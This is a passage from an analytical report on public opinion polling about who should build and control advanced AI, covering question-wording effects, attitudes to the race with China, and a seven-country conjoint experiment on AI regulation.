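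In a state-run project, the officials who decide whether to release the model are also accountable for building it. Nobody outside the project can stop them unless the law gives a court, legislature or other body that power. Public ownership falls between a state-run project and regulation. It would centralise a good deal of control, because the same seven people would vote in every large AI company, but the companies would still build separate systems.

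The nearest thing to a poll on state-run AI dates from September 2023, when the polling firm SSRS interviewed 1,006 adults for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023). Half heard a proposal for a publicly funded and publicly run technology hub, where scientists would work on AI for public problems, and 76% of them supported it. The other half heard about a hub that would compete with the big private companies, and 73% of them supported it. Both questions opened with policymakers' worries about the companies and gave no argument against the hub.

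Hearing an opposing argument might have changed the result. In the same survey, 77% backed a team of government AI experts when they heard only the case for it. When SSRS asked people to choose between such a team and private contractors, and included the complaint that government is already too big, 62% chose the government experts.

The hub would also be one of several organisations building AI. In that survey, 68% wanted to break up the big AI companies so that they didn't control the whole sector, and 76% agreed that the big technology companies should be regulated as public utilities, with equal access for small businesses and uniform prices. Respondents who backed both the hub and the break-up wanted more organisations building AI, which is nearly the opposite of a single national project.

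In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. An article in Lawfare argues that the Apollo programme would be a better model. Polls on either proposal, or on nationalising AI companies outright, are hard to find. Blue Rose Research (2026) concludes from its own polling that the public wants the government to protect people but has given it no mandate to run the AI industry, though this is the firm's summary of answers to many questions.

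A supporter of a national project could cite one older result. In a 2018 survey by Zhang and Dafoe, Americans put the most trust in university researchers (50%) and the US military (49%) to build AI, according to Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019). However, Zhang and Dafoe ran the survey more than four years before ChatGPT's release, and they did not ask whether the military should be the only builder.

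Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, asked directly who should be in control if superintelligence arrives, and 14,866 people had answered when he published the results. But they had chosen to take a survey that accompanied his book about AI, so their answers can't be treated as representative of voters. There is very little direct evidence on whether the public would accept one centralised superintelligence project, and a confident claim either way has to rely on polls about other questions.

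### An international body

The fullest comparison of possible operators of advanced AI comes from *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), a paper for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The three researchers work at RAND, an American research organisation, and surveyed 2,000 American adults through its survey panel in March and April 2025. They weighted the sample to match census figures on age, sex, race, education, income and household size.

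Respondents first rated, from one to ten, how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. The question gave the US government and a non-profit organisation as examples. Nearly half (48%) answered ten, and 78% answered six or more.

The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. Respondents could choose only one answer:

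- the US government
- a foreign government
- private firms
- a public-private partnership
- a multinational partnership
- no oversight necessary
- none of the above

The most popular answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an institution, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, while private firms and the US government had moderate support.

Some people who answered "none of the above" surely had no opinion or didn't want to give one, which is how Sargent and colleagues treat the answer. Others may have firmly believed that nobody on the list should have these systems, or that the systems shouldn't exist. When the Future of Life Institute asked whom people trusted for guidance on AI safety, one in five trusted nobody, so such people are not rare. Which group is larger matters because a campaign might win over people who haven't decided, but would find it much harder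 to win over people who have rejected every option.

The paper's two questions also cover different subjects, overseeing AI and operating it, although the paper discusses both as oversight. A respondent who wants private firms to run the systems and a federal agency to inspect them would rate oversight at ten and then choose private firms. The gap between wanting oversight and trusting an overseer is probably real, given what Fox News and Anthropic found, but this survey doesn't measure it cleanly.

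To see what lay behind the choices, the researchers fitted a multinomial logit model. It estimates how each characteristic of a respondent changes the odds of choosing a given institution over "none of the above", with the other characteristics held fixed. Each extra point on the oversight scale has a coefficient of 0.208 for a multinational partnership. To turn that into odds, one raises e to the power of the coefficient:

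e^0.208 ≈ 1.23.

Each additional point in a respondent's rating of oversight raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 23%, so a respondent who rated oversight at ten had nearly three times the odds of one who rated it at five. Each point also raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 12% and lowered the odds of choosing private firms by about 9%. The people most in favour of oversight were therefore drawn more to an international partnership than to their own government.

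Worry about China had a different effect. Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14% and private firms by about 11%. It had no clear effect on choosing a multinational partnership, so these estimates only weakly support the paper's suggestion that Americans may not accept governance by institutions outside the US until tensions with China ease.

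The odds of choosing a public-private partnership were nearly three times as high in households earning $100,000 or more as in those earning under $25,000. Men were more likely than women to choose private firms and both kinds of partnership.

These respondents also cared about national advantage. Seventy-two per cent rated American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten, and in a separate Gallup poll, 79% said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. Someone could want this and a multinational partnership if they imagined the US leading it. The answer option didn't say which countries would be members, so some people may have pictured the US and its allies, and others a body that included China. A referendum would have to specify the members.

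The same uncertainty applies to a "CERN for AI", a laboratory that member states would fund jointly, as European countries do for particle physics. It might also operate the most advanced AI systems. The multinational answer in the RAND survey is the closest available measure of support for such a laboratory.

Poll results differ on how popular international control is. It came first in the Future of Life Institute's survey and did well in RAND's, but only 20% of respondents in Anthropic's survey trusted international bodies, no more than trusted the federal government. Wording may explain much of the difference. The Future of Life Institute offered "international scientific organizations" as an option, and independent experts were by far the most trusted in Anthropic's survey, so people may have chosen that option mainly because they trust scientists.

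Support is higher for international bodies with a narrow job. The University of Maryland presented Americans with arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. After considering them, 74% were in favour, down from 81% in 2024. An agency that enforces a ban is much easier to accept than one that owns the most powerful technology in the world.

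A pilot study asked 79 Americans more directly about sole control. The participants, in groups of 39 and 40, rated statements from one to seven. The statement that no single country should have sole control over superintelligent AI averaged above 6 in both groups. The statement that a joint international project is the better alternative to a race averaged between 5.6 and 6.1, and trust in any single entity to control superintelligence averaged around 2.

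One reader objected that almost anyone would agree that no single country should have sole control of anything. I think this is right. Sole control of the wheat supply also sounds bad, so a score above 6 is weak evidence of what people think about superintelligence in particular. The reader found the result on a joint project more surprising, but thought it would depend on the exact wording and the rest of the survey.

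The pilot was also an experiment on whether two exercises would change attitudes to cooperation. One group answered a series of questions about whom they would trust with sole control, and the other imagined being president and deciding whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough. Neither exercise significantly changed attitudes, but an increase would have been hard to detect because the sample was small and ratings were already close to the top of the scale. A conjoint experiment in seven countries gives better evidence on international agreements, and much older polls cover international control of the atomic bomb and world government.

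### An AI that decides for people

Many Europeans say they would let an AI govern. IE University's *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019) covered eight countries. The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI* (2021) reported a follow-up in which 51% of Europeans supported cutting the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm.

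The Next Web's headline is overstated, because most parliamentarians might keep their seats under that proposal and some respondents may simply have liked the idea of fewer politicians. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports that majorities opposed the proposal in the United Kingdom (69%), the Netherlands (56%) and Germany (54%).

Rasmussen Reports polled 1,496 likely US voters under 40 for the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank (*Toplines*, 2025). If AI continued to improve, 41% would support taking power away from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI control the majority of policy decisions. Thirty-six per cent would let it determine people's rights, and 35% would give it control of all the world's largest militaries.

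An AI that commanded the world's largest militaries would be about as centralised as power could get, and the question's wording may have affected the 35% support for it. Respondents read that the purpose was to reduce deaths in war, but not that the AI might fail at this or that nobody might be able to take the armies back. The question on lawmakers began with a statement that many Americans were unhappy with their officials and politicians, and the one on rights began with dissatisfaction with the Constitution and the Supreme Court. Only 15% strongly supported AI control of the militaries, and 40% strongly opposed it.

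The Washington Times (2025) reported that 55% of young conservatives supported AI control of policy, against 28% of liberals. Robert Wyllie, a political scientist and one of several scholars the newspaper asked about the poll, took it as a sign of dissatisfaction with the people in government, since other surveys suggest that the young are rather pessimistic about technology. The wording of the questions makes his reading more plausible. The article may have been wrong to say that at least six in ten opposed these ideas, because the toplines show 49% against AI control of policy and 56% against each of the others, with about one in ten unsure.

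People are much less willing to let AI make decisions when they can picture being affected by them. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults that asked about hiring, lending, university admissions, parole and who gets a medical procedure first. For each of these, fewer than one in ten would let AI decide without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% wanted no AI involvement at all. The comparison with Rasmussen's poll is imperfect, because the Rutgers sample included older adults and its questions were about current AI, whereas Rasmussen's were about AI that had continued to improve. Even so, few people who would refuse to let an AI decide on their loan are likely to have thought through letting it decide on their rights.

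Some surveys ask how well an AI would decide, rather than whether it should have the power to decide. The Collective Intelligence Project found that 36.6% of 1,103 participants in 69 countries agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. The project's *Democracy and AI* gives 58% for a similar statement about local representatives, a large enough difference to matter when choosing which figure to quote. A smaller share, 28%, agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. Evidently, some people who think an AI would decide well still don't want it to overrule others.

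The same project found that people trust chatbots more than the companies that make them. Agnew, its research director, reports that 36.9% distrusted AI companies and 15.5% distrusted AI chatbots. Yet a company or government would have to train any AI that governed, and would have a large influence on its goals. Some people who would like an AI to replace their politicians may be imagining one that no company or government controls.

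## How question wording changes the answers

Many of the majorities in AI polls would be larger or smaller if the pollster had asked the question differently. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording or context rather than its substance. It can arise when a pollster asks people to agree with a statement, leaves out an alternative they would have preferred, gives one side's case first, or names a politician or a rival country.

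### Agree/disagree statements

People tend to agree with statements whatever their content, a bias survey researchers call acquiescence. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about three statements on control, and between 82% and 86% agreed with each. The most popular was that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. All three statements favoured more control, so anyone who agreed out of politeness or haste counted as a supporter of control.

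Like the poll question on the Sanders and Casar bill, the statement that got 84% agreement combined two points: that there is a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI, and that Congress should deal with it.

A pollster can measure acquiescence by giving half the sample the opposite statement, such as that companies should be free to build AI smarter than people before showing they can control it. The institute published no such test, but its survey can be roughly compared with the Future of Life Institute's, which offered several answers side by side. In the first, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. In the second, 64% said it should never be built, or not until it is proven safe. Some of the 18-point gap may come from the eight months between the polls or from their different samples. The 64% is still the better guide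 to a vote, because a ballot also puts the alternatives side by side.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which list every question from the June survey, also include eight proposals, each presented with arguments for and against. Support for these proposals ranged from 55% to 71%, well below the figures for the three statements. The proposals covered different subjects, though, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

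### Missing alternatives

A forced-choice question makes the respondent pick between stated alternatives. Acquiescence has little effect because there is no statement to agree with, but the result depends heavily on which alternatives the pollster offers.

The AI Policy Institute asked respondents to compare three positions on advanced AI, two at a time. The first was no regulation, with users responsible for any illegal activity. The second was mandatory "guardrails", meaning safety and security standards for the most advanced models. The third was a temporary ban on building anything more powerful than today's systems until research showed that such systems would be safe. Guardrails beat no regulation by 78% to 8% and the ban by 66% to 21%. The ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.

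Support for the same ban was therefore 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when it was guardrails. The higher figure includes everyone who would take almost any rules over none, while the lower one excludes people who would accept a ban but prefer guardrails. The order of preference stayed the same, with guardrails first, the ban second and no regulation last. Even so, whoever drafted a two-option referendum on AI could strongly influence whether a ban passed.

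Support for government oversight was also fairly stable. The institute counts eight questions on it, and between 59% and 78% chose or supported oversight in each. It says its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the toplines show that the guardrails option chosen by 78% mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, and no drawback. In the six oversight questions that did include a case against, such as red tape or slower innovation, support was lower, at 59% to 71%, but still a majority.

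The institute then tried the same approach on data centres. Respondents first chose between banning data centres in their community and allowing them with no AI-specific regulation. The ban led by 57% to 21%, with 22% unsure. When the alternative was data centres with AI guardrails, 38% chose the ban, 47% chose to allow data centres and 15% were unsure. Adding guardrails raised the share willing to allow data centres by 26 points, a net shift of 19 points from the ban and 7 from unsure.

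The institute says it used split-sample experiments, in which random parts of a sample see different versions of a question. Its toplines list a reduced number of respondents for two background questions but for none of the policy questions, which suggests that everyone answered all the data centre questions in turn. If so, people had already read about guardrails before they chose between guardrails and a ban, and that may have made guardrails look like the sensible answer. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in either case, because even with separate half-samples, the institute's stated margin of 4.2 points would mean a margin of about 8 points on the difference.

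The meaning of the 19 points is less clear. The guardrails covered AI safety, security, transparency and job protection such as retraining, but would not affect neighbours' electricity bills. Some respondents may have objected to unregulated AI all along, and others may have chosen the option that sounded like a compromise without thinking much about what it would change.

### One-sided preambles

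Many pollsters explain an AI policy before asking about it, since respondents may not have heard of it. The explanation can favour one side even if every sentence is true.

In spring 2023, technology leaders called for a pause on some AI research in an open letter. YouGov asked about the pause in three ways, one of which mentioned more than 1,000 signatories, and found 58% to 61% in support. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, then asked 2,444 American adults a more neutral version of the question. This version said only that "some" technology leaders had signed, and added that others disagreed. Of those asked, 51% supported the pause, 25% opposed it and 20% were neutral.

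The rewording may explain the lower figure, but the opposing view probably doesn't explain it alone, because one of YouGov's versions included a short statement of opposition and still found 60% support. Differences between the two samples could also matter. Rethink Priorities also asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, using wording very close to that of a Monmouth University poll. It found 70% in favour, while Monmouth had found 55%. That 15-point gap is larger than the one on the rewritten pause question.

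When chance decides which text people read, the groups should otherwise be alike, so differences in their answers probably come from the text. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about either the environmental benefits or the environmental harms of AI. Reading about the benefits lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. Each participant read only one side, whereas voters in a campaign would hear both, and the two messages might partly cancel out.

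### Named politicians and rivals

Respondents can infer from a name which side supports a policy. Naming Senator Sanders, for example, lowered Republican support for public ownership of AI stock by 11 points. The effect of naming a foreign rival is harder to predict, because both sides of the AI debate can cite the rival in their arguments.

In the June survey, 71% of likely voters preferred keeping powerful AI away from "America's enemies" and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% preferred giving developers the freedom to innovate. This wording made foreign rivals a reason to restrict AI. TIME reported an earlier AI Policy Institute poll, from June 2024, in which 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful option involved preventing the release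 of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use, so people worried about China could have chosen either answer.

A June 2026 question about shared international safety standards mentioned China in the argument against them. Respondents read that opponents say such agreements could slow American progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". Support was 55% and opposition 26%, the weakest result among the eight proposals with arguments on both sides. Among Republicans, support was 49% and opposition 33%. The mention of China may partly explain the weak result, although the same argument also warned about foreign governments gaining influence over American companies.

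### Sponsors with an interest in the answer

A poll's sponsor can choose the question wording, the alternatives offered and which results to headline. TIME describes the AI Policy Institute as a non-profit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, while the institute describes its research as independent.

The AI Policy Institute's press release *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) claims "majority support" for a local data centre with guardrails. That majority comes from a question in which the only alternative was a data centre without rules. When people could also refuse the data centre, only 47% chose the one with guardrails. The release also says that majorities of both parties would accept a regulated data centre. When refusal was an option, only Republicans had a majority in favour, at 54%, while Democrats split evenly,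 44% to 44%.

Other sponsors have also got results that suit them. Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy, commissioned a poll in the same month. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) reports that voters were receptive to data centres running on wind and solar power. One sponsor attached AI guardrails and the other clean electricity, and each found that its own condition won people over. Both could be right, especially since Global Strategy Group calls opinion on data centres "deeply fluid", but almost any reasonable-sounding condition might also have worked.

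Readers who are suspicious of a poll's sponsor can check its work. The AI Policy Institute published its full questionnaire, so readers can see that its press release overstates the result. Pollsters without a stake in AI policy provide another check. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), 61% of adults opposed a local data centre in June and July, close to the institute's 57%. The institute's 57% therefore looks sound, while its 38% estimates how many people would still refuse after being offered a compromise.

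The institute also cites a 2023 study in which it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions and got similar results. This supports its choice of panel but does little to show whether the questions were slanted, because the wording was identical and any slant would have appeared in both polls. Published questionnaires also don't show which polls a sponsor decided not to release.

### Rivalry with China

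The argument most likely to persuade cautious voters to support building superintelligence is that China will build it if America doesn't. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that American politicians already use the race with China to argue for light regulation, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that the way to win is to "outrace them in innovation". In a referendum on superintelligence, the side in favour would surely make a similar argument.

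Most people want American leadership in AI when a question asks about it alone. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% rated its importance at six or more, including 37% who gave it the top score of ten. Concern about China becoming the leader was almost identical. RAND concludes that the public appears to see winning the race as a top national priority.

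The survey doesn't support that conclusion very well, because respondents rated leadership without comparing it with anything else. Someone could rate it a ten without being willing to give up anything for it. AP-NORC's September 2026 poll covered several goals for government policy on AI, and the Los Angeles Times reports that slightly under half of adults called competing with China extremely or very important, compared with about eight in ten for human control and for protecting workers. Respondents could have rated every goal highly, but many didn't rate competing with China that way.

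In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% called American leadership extremely or very important and another 34% called it somewhat important, for a total of 77%. That is close to RAND's 72% and to the 79% who called an American advantage important in Gallup's poll. The three polls mostly agree, but a writer can report Pew's result as either a large majority or a minority, depending on whether they count "somewhat important."

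Trade-off questions are more useful because they make respondents choose what to give up. Gallup's finding that 80% put safety ahead of speed comes from a 2025 survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works to strengthen American competitiveness in technology. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that only 9% wanted the fastest possible development even with fewer rules on safety and data security. This result is more convincing because a group devoted to competitiveness had no obvious reason to want it. But the wording slightly favoured caution by describing one option as maintaining rules and the other as reducing them.

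Pollsters who named China or other competitors have also found majorities for caution. Vox reported a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute in September 2023 that put the "better us than China" argument in five different questions, and a majority rejected it each time. In one of them, 67% wanted to restrict how powerful AI models can become even though American companies might fall behind China. Getting the same result with five wordings is stronger evidence than getting it with one, but the same sponsor commissioned all five.

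Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* provides a check from an organisation that does not campaign for a slowdown. In its December 2025 poll, eight in ten registered voters favoured careful development, and two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026 found 73% for safe development and 23% for staying ahead. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025) found a similar balance, and its figures are in the table with the others. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 still preferred stricter rules when the question mentioned possibly ceding the lead to China.

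| Poll | Cautious option | Share | Faster option | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, Sept 2023 (Vox) | Restrict how powerful models can become, though US companies may fall behind China | 67% | Disagreed | 14% |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Strict rules, even if innovation slows | 62% | Fewer rules, for innovation and competitiveness | 20% |
| Gallup, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | Maintain safety and security rules, even if slower | 80% | Develop as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 9% |
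| Fox News, Dec 2025 | Careful development to manage risks | About 80% | Rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China | About 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | More active safety review before release | 69% | No new review requirements; help US companies develop quickly | 19% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, Sept 2026 | Safe development | 73% | Staying ahead | 23% |

Caution wins every time, by at least 42 points, though the other questions leave the price of caution as vague as Gallup's did.

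### How one person can give both answers

In Gallup's survey, at least 59% of adults said both that leading in AI is important and that they support rules that might lose the country its lead, since the totals for the two answers were 80% and 79%. Giving both answers doesn't necessarily mean that people haven't thought about it. CBS News found a similar combination in September 2026, when most people said the country must develop AI faster than China and yet wanted it to slow down.

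These answers are compatible because respondents have to rank their goals only in the trade-off question. Ruth, the invented nurse from Ohio, thinks a hostile government could use AI to shut down her old hospital, so she wants the United States to stay ahead. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten Americans think it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments will attack the country with AI within 20 years. Ruth also thinks an untested American system could shut down the hospital by itself, so she wants testing first. If the country is two years ahead and testing takes one year, it can test the system and still be ahead.

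Her position gets harder to keep as the lead shrinks. If a Chinese laboratory were going to finish a superintelligence next month, an American delay would determine only who built it first, not whether it was built. Knowing this, she might support an emergency national project, even under a president she disliked. She might instead prefer a treaty, or decide that an uncontrollable system is equally dangerous whoever switches it on. Her answers to the existing polls are consistent with all three.

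### The untested question

There is some evidence that mentioning competition with China increases support for faster AI development. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked Americans which AI policies they preferred, had them consider China becoming the world leader in AI, and asked again. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that the public rejects the race argument outright, though two-thirds still didn't choose the fastest option. The size of the shift is hard to interpret because people asked the same question twice may guess that the pollster expects them to change their minds, or may repeat their first answer to look consistent.

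In the same poll, 74% of respondents didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. This distrust could matter as much as the race, because a voter who thinks a treaty is worthless has one fewer alternative to building powerful AI.

An older randomised experiment found smaller effects. In a 2018 survey described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Zhang and Dafoe assigned some respondents to read one of three short articles about an AI arms race. One argued for investing heavily to stay ahead of China, and two warned of catastrophic war. Respondents then rated two statements, that the United States should invest more in military AI and that it should work hard to cooperate with China. The pro-racing article made little difference. Only one warning, which quoted Elon Musk, clearly shifted opinion, reducing support for military investment.

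That offers opponents of a race little reassurance, because everybody in the experiment, including people who read no article, had first learned that analysts believed an arms race was beginning. The comparison shows what an extra argument adds once people already have a race in mind, but not the effect of bringing up the race. Answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, so people who wanted more military AI were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation.

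Randomised experiments from 2025 and 2026 have mostly dealt with related subjects. Zhang and Zu, in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, varied whether a technology belonged to the respondent's own country, a friendly one or a competitor. In their pilot of 199 Americans, support for encouraging the use of an advanced technology averaged 3.5 when it was domestic and 2.6 when a competitor owned it. Cheng (2026), in *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, also studies how nationalism affects views of foreign and domestic AI. But people who refuse to use a Chinese chatbot may still not want the US to build superintelligence. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers seven countries, but its experiment is about the design of AI regulation.

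Few, if any, published experiments tell some respondents that China is about to build superintelligence first and then ask whether the United States should build it. Pew found that 36% of Americans already think China is more advanced in AI, 12% think the United States is, and a third are unsure. These beliefs are a poor substitute for such an experiment, because a country that is behind still has time to catch up or negotiate, unlike one whose rival is about to finish.

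A good test would randomly vary whether China is years or weeks away and whether inspectors could verify an agreement to stop. Researchers would also ask who should run the American project, because people who would race through private companies might not accept a single state laboratory. They would need roughly 1,600 respondents for each of the four versions, or about 6,300 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect when opinion is evenly divided.

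## Comparisons between countries

Most polling on advanced AI comes from the United States, but a superintelligence built there would affect people everywhere. China is the most likely rival to build one, and public opinion there is much harder to study. In several large surveys from 2025 and 2026, researchers asked people in many countries the same questions about AI. The results show whether Americans' caution and wish for government involvement are common elsewhere.

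### An experiment in seven countries

The most detailed comparison is *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, political scientists at Swedish universities. The survey company Dynata questioned 14,239 adults for the study in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

It was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal for regulating AI had three features:

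- Its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

Respondents saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each set of three opened with a short text on the hopes and worries in that area. For warfare, the hopes were advantages on the battlefield, and the worries were arms races and the loss of human responsibility. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

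Ruth, the invented nurse from Ohio, wants safety and wants several countries involved. If she has to choose between national safety rules and international rules to promote innovation, both written by governments, she must give up one of these aims. An ordinary poll would record her support for each, but not which she would give up. Over thousands of such choices, safety proposals come with the same mix of other features as innovation proposals, so if people choose the safety proposals more often, safety is the reason.

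Across the seven countries combined, respondents preferred safety to innovation, government to firms, and international rules to national ones. Safety made about four times as much difference as either of the other features.

### What a 12-point gap means

The marginal mean for safety is how often respondents chose a safety proposal, averaged over the other features. Since respondents chose half of the proposals they saw, a feature that made no difference would have a marginal mean of 50%. The marginal mean was about 56% for safety and about 44% for innovation, a gap of 12 points.

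Safety's marginal mean of 56% understates how often it beat innovation, because the mean includes many pairs in which both proposals had the same purpose. When both were about safety, respondents chose one and rejected the other, so safety scored 50% whatever they thought of it. These pairs pull the mean towards 50%.

If the software had drawn every feature independently, half the pairs would have tied on purpose. A 12-point gap overall would then require a 24-point gap in the other half, with safety winning 62% to 38%. But Lundgren and Tallberg's software never showed two identical proposals, which changes the sum a little. Three features with two options each make eight possible proposals. Whichever comes first, seven remain for the second place, of which three share its purpose and four don't. So the purpose differed in four-sevenths of pairs, or 57%. If safety won a share w of those pairs,

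gap = 4/7 × (w − (1 − w)) = 4/7 × (2w − 1).

The unrounded gap is 12.5 points, which makes w about 0.61. Safety therefore won about 61% of the pairs in which it competed with innovation.

The same formula gives much weaker results for the other features. Each had a gap of about 2.9 points, so government rules beat firms' rules in between 52% and 53% of the pairs where they competed, and international rules beat national ones about as often. With so many choices these differences are too large to be chance, but they are close to a coin toss. Being listed first helped a proposal more, since respondents chose the first of the two 56% of the time. (The order was random, so this habit doesn't bias the results.)

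The 61% is a share of choices, not of respondents. It could mean that 61% of respondents always put safety first and 39% always put innovation first, or that 22% always chose safety and the other 78% ignored the purpose and split evenly. In a referendum, safety would win clearly in the first case, but in the second the result would depend on people with no strong view. Some respondents certainly weren't reading closely. About 39% failed an attention check that told them to tick only radio and TikTok in a list of news sources, although the check was demanding and those who passed had only slightly stronger preferences.

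The ratings suggest that most people would have tolerated any of the proposals. The paper's estimates imply an average rating of about 4.8 out of 7 for the most popular combination, international safety rules written by governments, and about 4.5 for the least popular, national rules for innovation written by firms. Both are above the neutral score of 4.

The preference for government over firms also grew as the survey went on. Compared with the first set of questions, the gap was 4 points larger in the second set and 3 points larger in the third. The average gap was 2.9 points, so the gap in the first set must have been under one point. Respondents may have worked out what they thought by answering several questions, practice that a voter answering a single ballot question would not get.

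The experiment didn't cover superintelligence. The introductory texts mentioned call centres, facial recognition and attack drones. Under every proposal, AI would continue to develop under some set of rules, so participants could not choose to stop it. The government would only write rules, not build or run the most powerful system.

### Where the seven countries differ

The table gives the gap for each feature in percentage points. A minus sign means respondents leaned the other way, and brackets mark gaps small enough to be due to chance.

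| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | (0.4) |
| South Africa | 14.2 | (−3.0) | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | (3.0) | (1.6) | 5.4 |
| China | (1.3) | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Americans chose safety in about 65% of the pairs where it competed with innovation, which is consistent with the many American polls in which more people favour caution than speed. Their preference for government over firms was surprisingly small, given how heavily likely voters favoured government-led standards in AI Policy Institute polling. Both results can be right because a conjoint experiment measures how much each feature weighs in the choice. Someone who would rather have the government write the rules may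 still pick the firms' proposal when it is the one that puts safety first. Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules.

The pattern is quite different in China, where government authority mattered most. Chinese respondents were also the only ones to prefer national rules. Their lean towards safety was slight and not statistically significant (p = 0.072). If they had no preference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%.

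A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that people are indifferent, but its confidence interval shows how large their preference could plausibly be. China's interval runs from just below zero to 2.7 points, so any preference for safety there is much smaller than Britain's 22 points. India's runs from just below zero to 6.2 points, so its result isn't significant either, though this is reported only in the paper's supplement. Both results become significant without the survey weights. India's result is less precise because its sample included few people with little schooling, and the weighting counted some of them as more than 17 people each.

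Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put more weight on growth because both countries have large AI industries and are at an earlier stage of development. That is plausible, but two such countries are too few to test it. Respondents clearly preferred safety in South Africa and Brazil, which are in the same World Bank income group as China, and in Britain and the United States, which have large AI industries.

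The area of use made the most difference to support for international rules. Respondents favoured them over national rules by 5.0 points for warfare, 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing, presumably because one country's weapons threaten people in others. Superintelligence would also threaten people in other countries. But even on warfare, Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. A treaty on superintelligence would need both governments, and China and the United States were the only two countries in the experiment where the public didn't favour international rules. An American president could probably still sign such a treaty without offending the public, since Americans didn't strongly prefer to act alone.

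The paper concludes that the American approach to AI, which emphasises innovation, self-regulation by firms and national rules, conflicts sharply with public preferences, including those of Americans. The evidence for this is strong on innovation but weak on self-regulation. Americans gave no clear answer on national rules, so policy there does not contradict their preferences.

### Military AI in nine countries

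A state that built superintelligence would probably want its armed forces to use it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports what people think of military uses of AI that already exist or could soon exist. Between 28 January and 2 March 2026, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 internet users in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

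Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The mildest was analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes. The most extreme was an AI-controlled defence system that would find and destroy enemy units without human intervention.

People accepted most of these uses. In every country they rated the non-lethal uses higher than the lethal ones and the autonomous weapon lowest. But the weapon's average rating fell below the neutral score of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89. It was 4.15 in Germany, 4.31 in the United States and 5.06 in Taiwan.

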